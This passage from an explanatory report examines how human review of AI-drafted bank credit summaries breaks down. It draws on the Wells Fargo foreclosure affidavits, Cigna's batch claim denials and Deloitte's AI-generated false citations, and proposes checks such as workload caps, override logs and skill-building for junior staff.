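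The signers held titles that implied authority, such as "vice president of loan documentation", but the titles came with no duty except signing. One signer had previously worked in a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. Notaries were supposed to provide a second check by watching each signature, but they routinely didn't watch, and they stamped up to 1,000 documents a day.

Signers told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload, and in March 2008 the bank responded by cutting the turnaround from between five and seven days to one or two. Affidavits arrived at 9 a.m. and had to be signed by noon, and staff were encouraged by email to set aside 30 minutes a day for the job. They often had more than 100 to sign, so 30 minutes would allow less than 18 seconds for each.

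To find out how many people the work needed, one mid-level manager began a two-week trial in which she and her staff read and verified every affidavit before signing it. Within days, senior managers noticed the backlog and ordered her to go back to signing affidavits without reading them.

Other companies did much the same. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* reports that HUD's reviews of five companies reached broadly similar conclusions, and that an employee at Ally claimed to have signed up to 10,000 documents a month. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) covered 14 mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle foreclosures. Most had too few staff, and examiners criticised an undue emphasis on output and timelines. Internal audits at all 14 had failed to identify specific weaknesses.

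The same review helps explain how the practice could last. Examiners read about 2,800 files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that the servicers could generally prove their right to foreclose. When an affidavit gave the wrong amount, it was typically off by less than $500. Only a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower had already been approved for a trial of easier terms. Managers therefore saved time on every unread affidavit and saw serious harm from only a few. A bank whose AI summaries are mostly right would get the same misleading feedback.

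In April 2011, regulators took enforcement action against all 14 servicers. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Statement for the Record* (2011), the orders covered staffing, training and quality control, and required each company to hire an independent firm to re-examine two years of foreclosures. In February 2012, the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a proposed $25 billion settlement with Wells Fargo and four other servicers over foreclosure violations.

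Wells Fargo began training its signers in October 2010, but the HUD inspectors still had doubts. The signers were now checking some figures against a screen of compiled data instead of the bank's underlying records. A credit reviewer would make the same mistake by checking an AI summary against the spreading software's output, because the summary's figures may have come from that output.

### Cigna's batch denials

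In a more recent case, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents.

Cigna's PXDX system compares each claim with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepts for particular illnesses, and flags mismatches. A company doctor then signs the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. Because PXDX matches codes and doesn't write text, the case is evidence about the sign-off but not about language models.

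Cost seems to have been the main reason. Former executives said that processing a conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. The executive who developed the system said that having doctors review each denial would have meant hiring many more doctors. Banks face a similar temptation with small loans, because a proper inspection can look expensive relative to the profit.

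Cigna was also unlikely to learn about its mistakes from patients. In one document, it estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing by both sides in a California lawsuit, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

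The patients suing Cigna argue that state law and the company's own promises required a doctor to judge each case. The court dismissed their main claim for benefits but let two others proceed, one for breach of fiduciary duty and one under California's unfair competition law. When the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) was filed on 24 August, the parties were still gathering evidence and trial was set for November 2027, so no court had decided whether the reviews were adequate.

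Cigna's defence is partly reasonable. If a written rule and two codes settle a case, a doctor may have little to add, and a quick decision could be correct. But then the doctor's signature adds little assurance, so the company should defend the rule instead. Similarly, a bank can let software check that 6.0 divided by 4.0 is 1.50, as long as it doesn't record the check as a human inspection.

The earliest sign that reviewers are approving summaries without reading them is usually that they approve more in a day than they have time to inspect. If a reviewer has five hours a day for inspections and the quickest kind takes 15 minutes, they can properly approve at most 20 summaries a day. The workflow service can hold the 21st and alert someone outside lending.

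A cap prevents the most obvious abuse but doesn't add capacity. To add it, a bank should repeat the Wells Fargo manager's trial, this time with senior support. The team inspects everything properly for two weeks, and the backlog shows how many reviewers the bank needs. Management has to agree beforehand to hire those people or cut the number of AI summaries. Otherwise, the result will be as unwelcome as it was in the original trial.

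### A late edit at Deloitte

The Australian government's employment department, DEWR, hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the rules and software behind its system of penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that don't exist. It also contained a made-up court quotation, according to TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes the partial refund. TechRadar reports that Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its A$440,000 fee.

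The errors came in at the end of the work. In a letter to Australia's finance department on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said its team had finished the review and was preparing the text for publication when it used AI to shorten an existing summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, the team used a list of sources and a style guide. These tasks probably looked clerical, but a model asked to complete a citation may invent the missing part. Shortening a summary is also risky because the model has only someone's account of the case and can't check it against the judgment.

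Deloitte had a review step before publication, which the firm said in September had corrected some errors and missed others. Its staff had also learned in training to check all AI output against the sources. But six weeks later, in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two statements could both be true if someone looked over the references without opening each source. Deloitte did not explain in either letter who did the checking or how long they had.

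Someone outside Deloitte noticed the errors first. A media enquiry released by DEWR shows that a welfare academic took concerns about the report to a journalist, and the Australian Financial Review contacted Deloitte on 22 August about four suspect references. Deloitte then re-examined the whole report and found more errors. DEWR published the corrected version with a note in its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) about "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", though TechRadar counted more than a dozen false references removed. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 without giving details of the new corrections, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

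The equivalent in a bank would be a banker asking a chatbot to tidy the citations or trim the covenant section after the reviewer has accepted the summary. The chatbot could shorten the packaging manufacturer's guarantee "up to 2 million dollars" to "a guarantee" to save a line. A release service that compares hashes would block the changed text and send it back for review. But Deloitte's staff apparently did review their AI output, so a second review isn't enough by itself. The reviewer should also open every source that the edited text cites and record the page. A bank can spot the problem early by searching for approved summaries that someone edited in the last hour before the committee's deadline.

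### Creeping scope

Legal 500 describes a scenario, written by lawyers, in which a spreading tool gradually comes to influence risk ratings. It is not a reported case at a named bank, but it is plausible because each new feature saves time and none seems large enough to need a policy decision.

In an example from another field, DEWR had agreed, after an internal assessment, to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code for Deloitte's report. The false references came from a separate use of AI on the report's text. Deloitte's letter mentions the department's consent only for the code analysis. Approval for the first use may have made the second feel routine, though the letter doesn't confirm this.

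Legal 500 suggests questions that a bank should be able to answer about any tool that affects lending, such as who owns it internally, what data it uses, whether people can override it and what happens when it is wrong. It is easy to forget to ask them again after the tool changes. Every quarter, a bank could compare the tasks its policy permits for each tool with the tasks in the tool's usage log. If the spreading software is permitted only to copy figures but the log shows 40 drafted paragraphs, someone has to approve the new use or switch it off.

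A log won't show how much people rely on what they read. A portfolio manager could lower a borrower's rating because of a warning on the spreading screen without mentioning it. The bank can find some of these cases by asking what prompted each rating change. If "system alert" becomes a common answer, the tool is already part of the credit decision, regardless of the bank's policy.

### Overrides that become routine

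Most banks will want an emergency procedure for a memo that has to reach the committee today. If that procedure allows uninspected summaries, people will probably use it more each month. The first override involves a real emergency and usually causes no visible harm, which makes the next request easier to grant. Wells Fargo managers put a deadline ahead of checking affidavits for more than two years, but that shortcut was the normal process from the start. The case therefore doesn't show an exception gradually becoming a habit, though that is a plausible risk for a credit department.

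A few overrides can let through a disproportionate number of errors. In the invented month from the measurement example, 72 errors in 200 summaries reach the reviewers, who catch 60 percent of them, so about 29 escape. If 20 summaries skip inspection and contain an average share of the errors, about 33 escape. But late summaries are often late because something in the file is confusing. Suppose those 20 contain a quarter of the errors, or 18. All 18 escape, along with 40 percent of the other 54, for a total of about 40, which is over a third more than if reviewers had inspected every summary.

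The first sign is repeated overrides, such as the same team or reason appearing in the override log three months in a row. By then, the deadline is a planning problem. The best fix is an emergency procedure that omits the AI summary instead of skipping the inspection. The banker can write the section from the accounts, or the committee can meet with the section blank and decide whether to wait. The inconvenience of both options discourages people from using them without good reason.

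A bank that keeps a true override can no longer claim that uninspected summaries stay out of its memos. It should at least mark the text as uninspected, require approval from someone without a lending target, and inspect the summary before any money goes out.

### Thresholds loosened to clear a backlog

A manager can shorten a queue by changing what the checks flag or how closely people look, without skipping any inspections. In the citation experiment by Xu and colleagues, lowering the second model's cutoff from 0.8 to 0.5 would have sent 13 fewer calculations to a person but let five more unsupported ones through.

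A bank can save review time even more easily by changing its inspection tiers. Suppose it raises the threshold for a full inspection from 5 million dollars to 10 million, which moves 10 of its 20 monthly full inspections to the standard tier. Each of those takes one hour instead of three, so the bank saves 20 of its 150 monthly review hours. The approval records still show compliance, because every summary received the inspection that the new policy required.

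Lowering the cutoff may be right if the old one sent hundreds of sound claims to reviewers, because it could give them more time for the difficult ones. But a queue that shrinks when the bank has no more reviewers and no fewer summaries is a warning sign. Before changing a threshold, a bank should therefore require evidence on errors from a sample of the claims that would no longer be reviewed. The person responsible for the backlog shouldn't approve the change, and any temporary setting needs an end date that the software enforces.

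### Reviewers judged on speed

ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. The article doesn't establish whether pay or promotion depended on the numbers. The foreclosure examiners also noted an emphasis on output and timelines. Neither source establishes exactly how this pressure affected the quality of review.

A credit department could slip into the same habit without any bad intent. A manager can easily see how many summaries each reviewer finished last month. Measuring how many errors that reviewer caught is much harder, and with five seeded errors a month, a reasonably reliable score would take years. At appraisal time, the manager will be tempted to rely on the count of finished summaries because it is more precise.

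When appraisals or bonuses depend on individual speed, reviewers who slow down for difficult files may be the first to notice. They start asking to swap complicated borrowers for simple ones, or leave the complicated files untouched while they work through the easy ones. To prevent this, the bank can keep individual speed out of appraisals and bonuses, and use review times to plan staffing and question impossibly fast approvals. A target for the whole queue's waiting time still makes sense, because management can meet it by adding reviewers.

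### Alerts too numerous to read

Each new automated check can be worthwhile on its own and still make the reviewer's job worse. The second-model judge from the earlier example raises 3.25 flags per summary, so a bank with 200 summaries a month gets 650 flags, about 490 of them false. Examining all 650 at three minutes each takes 32.5 hours, more than a fifth of the reviewers' workload. Another judge with a similar flag rate could take nearly as much time again.

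Legal 500 warns that an ignored alert, the queue it sat in and the log of responses can all become evidence in a bankruptcy or a lawsuit, for instance to show that the bank knew about a problem or departed from its own policy. This warning is an argument, not a reported case. A bank that stores 650 flags and reads 100 has a dated record of the 550 it didn't read. Still, an alert doesn't automatically count as legal knowledge, since much depends on the law, the loan documents and who received it.

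Reviewers who have stopped reading flags tend to dismiss them in groups or within a second or two. When a bank sees this pattern, it should find the checks whose flags almost never lead to a correction, and retune or remove those checks. It shouldn't judge by frequency alone, because a check that catches a missing guarantee twice a year may matter more than one that corrects a rounding error every day. Combining flags about the same claim is safer than deleting them, because it gives the reviewer fewer items without losing information.

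### Loss of skill

A junior analyst who builds EBITDA from the accounts of 50 borrowers learns where companies put insurance payments, property sales and other one-off gains. If a model does the spreading and the analyst only confirms it, the analyst may never learn this. In ten years, that analyst could be the senior credit officer whose inspection the gate relies on. This is a forecast, and the loss could be small if checking AI summaries teaches similar lessons.

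The Wells Fargo signers were reviewers who lacked the necessary skill from the start. Most said that neither their education nor their work history had prepared them to sign, and the bank gave them an impressive title but no training. A bank whose junior staff never build an analysis could slowly end up with reviewers who also lack the skill, even if they are better qualified and the review procedure is more convincing.

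The bank may first notice that its review gates have stopped working when the AI drafting tool goes down. Teams that once wrote their sections in two days now take a week without it or ask for an exception. Another early sign is a presenter who can't tell the committee how a figure in the memo was calculated.

One fix is to have each junior prepare one analysis a month from the source documents before seeing any AI output. With ten juniors, that would cover 5 percent of the 200 memos. The bank could then generate AI summaries for the same borrowers and compare them with the juniors' analyses, which would train the juniors and produce data on the model's errors. The exercise would slow those ten memos, and managers under pressure will be tempted to cancel it. Experienced reviewers should also repeat their competence test every year or two, partly without AI, because their skills can fade.

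### Blame without authority

An approval record contains the reviewer's name and the time of the decision, but not normally the manager's instruction to clear 30 files by noon. When an error surfaces a year later, the record makes the reviewer look responsible, even if they had little chance of stopping it. Ben Green made this argument about human oversight in government.

Wells Fargo is a documented case of reviewers lacking power. Signers complained and got tighter deadlines, and the manager who tried to check the affidavits had to stop. The HUD review attributes the failure to the bank's lack of effective control, and the proposed settlement was with the companies. The review doesn't show that the bank blamed the signers for the errors. Unfair blame is still a plausible risk for credit reviewers, and a bank can reduce it in advance.

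Reviewers often give the first warning that a gate is failing, by asking for more time or keeping private notes of what their managers told them. A bank can make such notes unnecessary by recording these problems in the approval system. The approval screen should offer "not inspected: too little time" as a valid result, which holds the summary and notifies someone outside lending. The system can also store the reviewer's queue length and any requests for more time or documents. After an error, investigators should examine these conditions before the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer who had three hours, the full file and real authority but approved the summary unread is still responsible.

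| Failure | Evidence | First sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without reading | Documented in foreclosures; alleged and disputed at Cigna | More approvals than the working day allows | Test how long real inspection takes, then staff for it |
| Unchecked late edits | Documented at Deloitte | Changes just before the deadline | Inspect the new version and open every cited source |
| Creeping scope | Scenario for lenders | Tasks in the usage log that the policy doesn't list | Compare the two every quarter |
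| Routine overrides | Plausible | The same team or reason keeps recurring | Leave out the summary, not the inspection |
| Loosened thresholds | Plausible | The queue shrinks with no new reviewers | Require error data and an end date |
| Judging by speed | Speed tracking documented at Cigna; effect on quality plausible | Difficult files wait while easy ones move | Keep individual speed out of appraisals |
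| Too many alerts | Argued by lawyers | Reviewers dismiss flags in groups | Combine, retune or remove weak checks |
| Loss of skill | Plausible | Teams struggle when AI drafting stops | Have juniors build some analyses from the sources |
| Blame without authority | Lack of power documented at Wells Fargo; blame plausible | Reviewers keep private notes | Record workload and let reviewers refuse |
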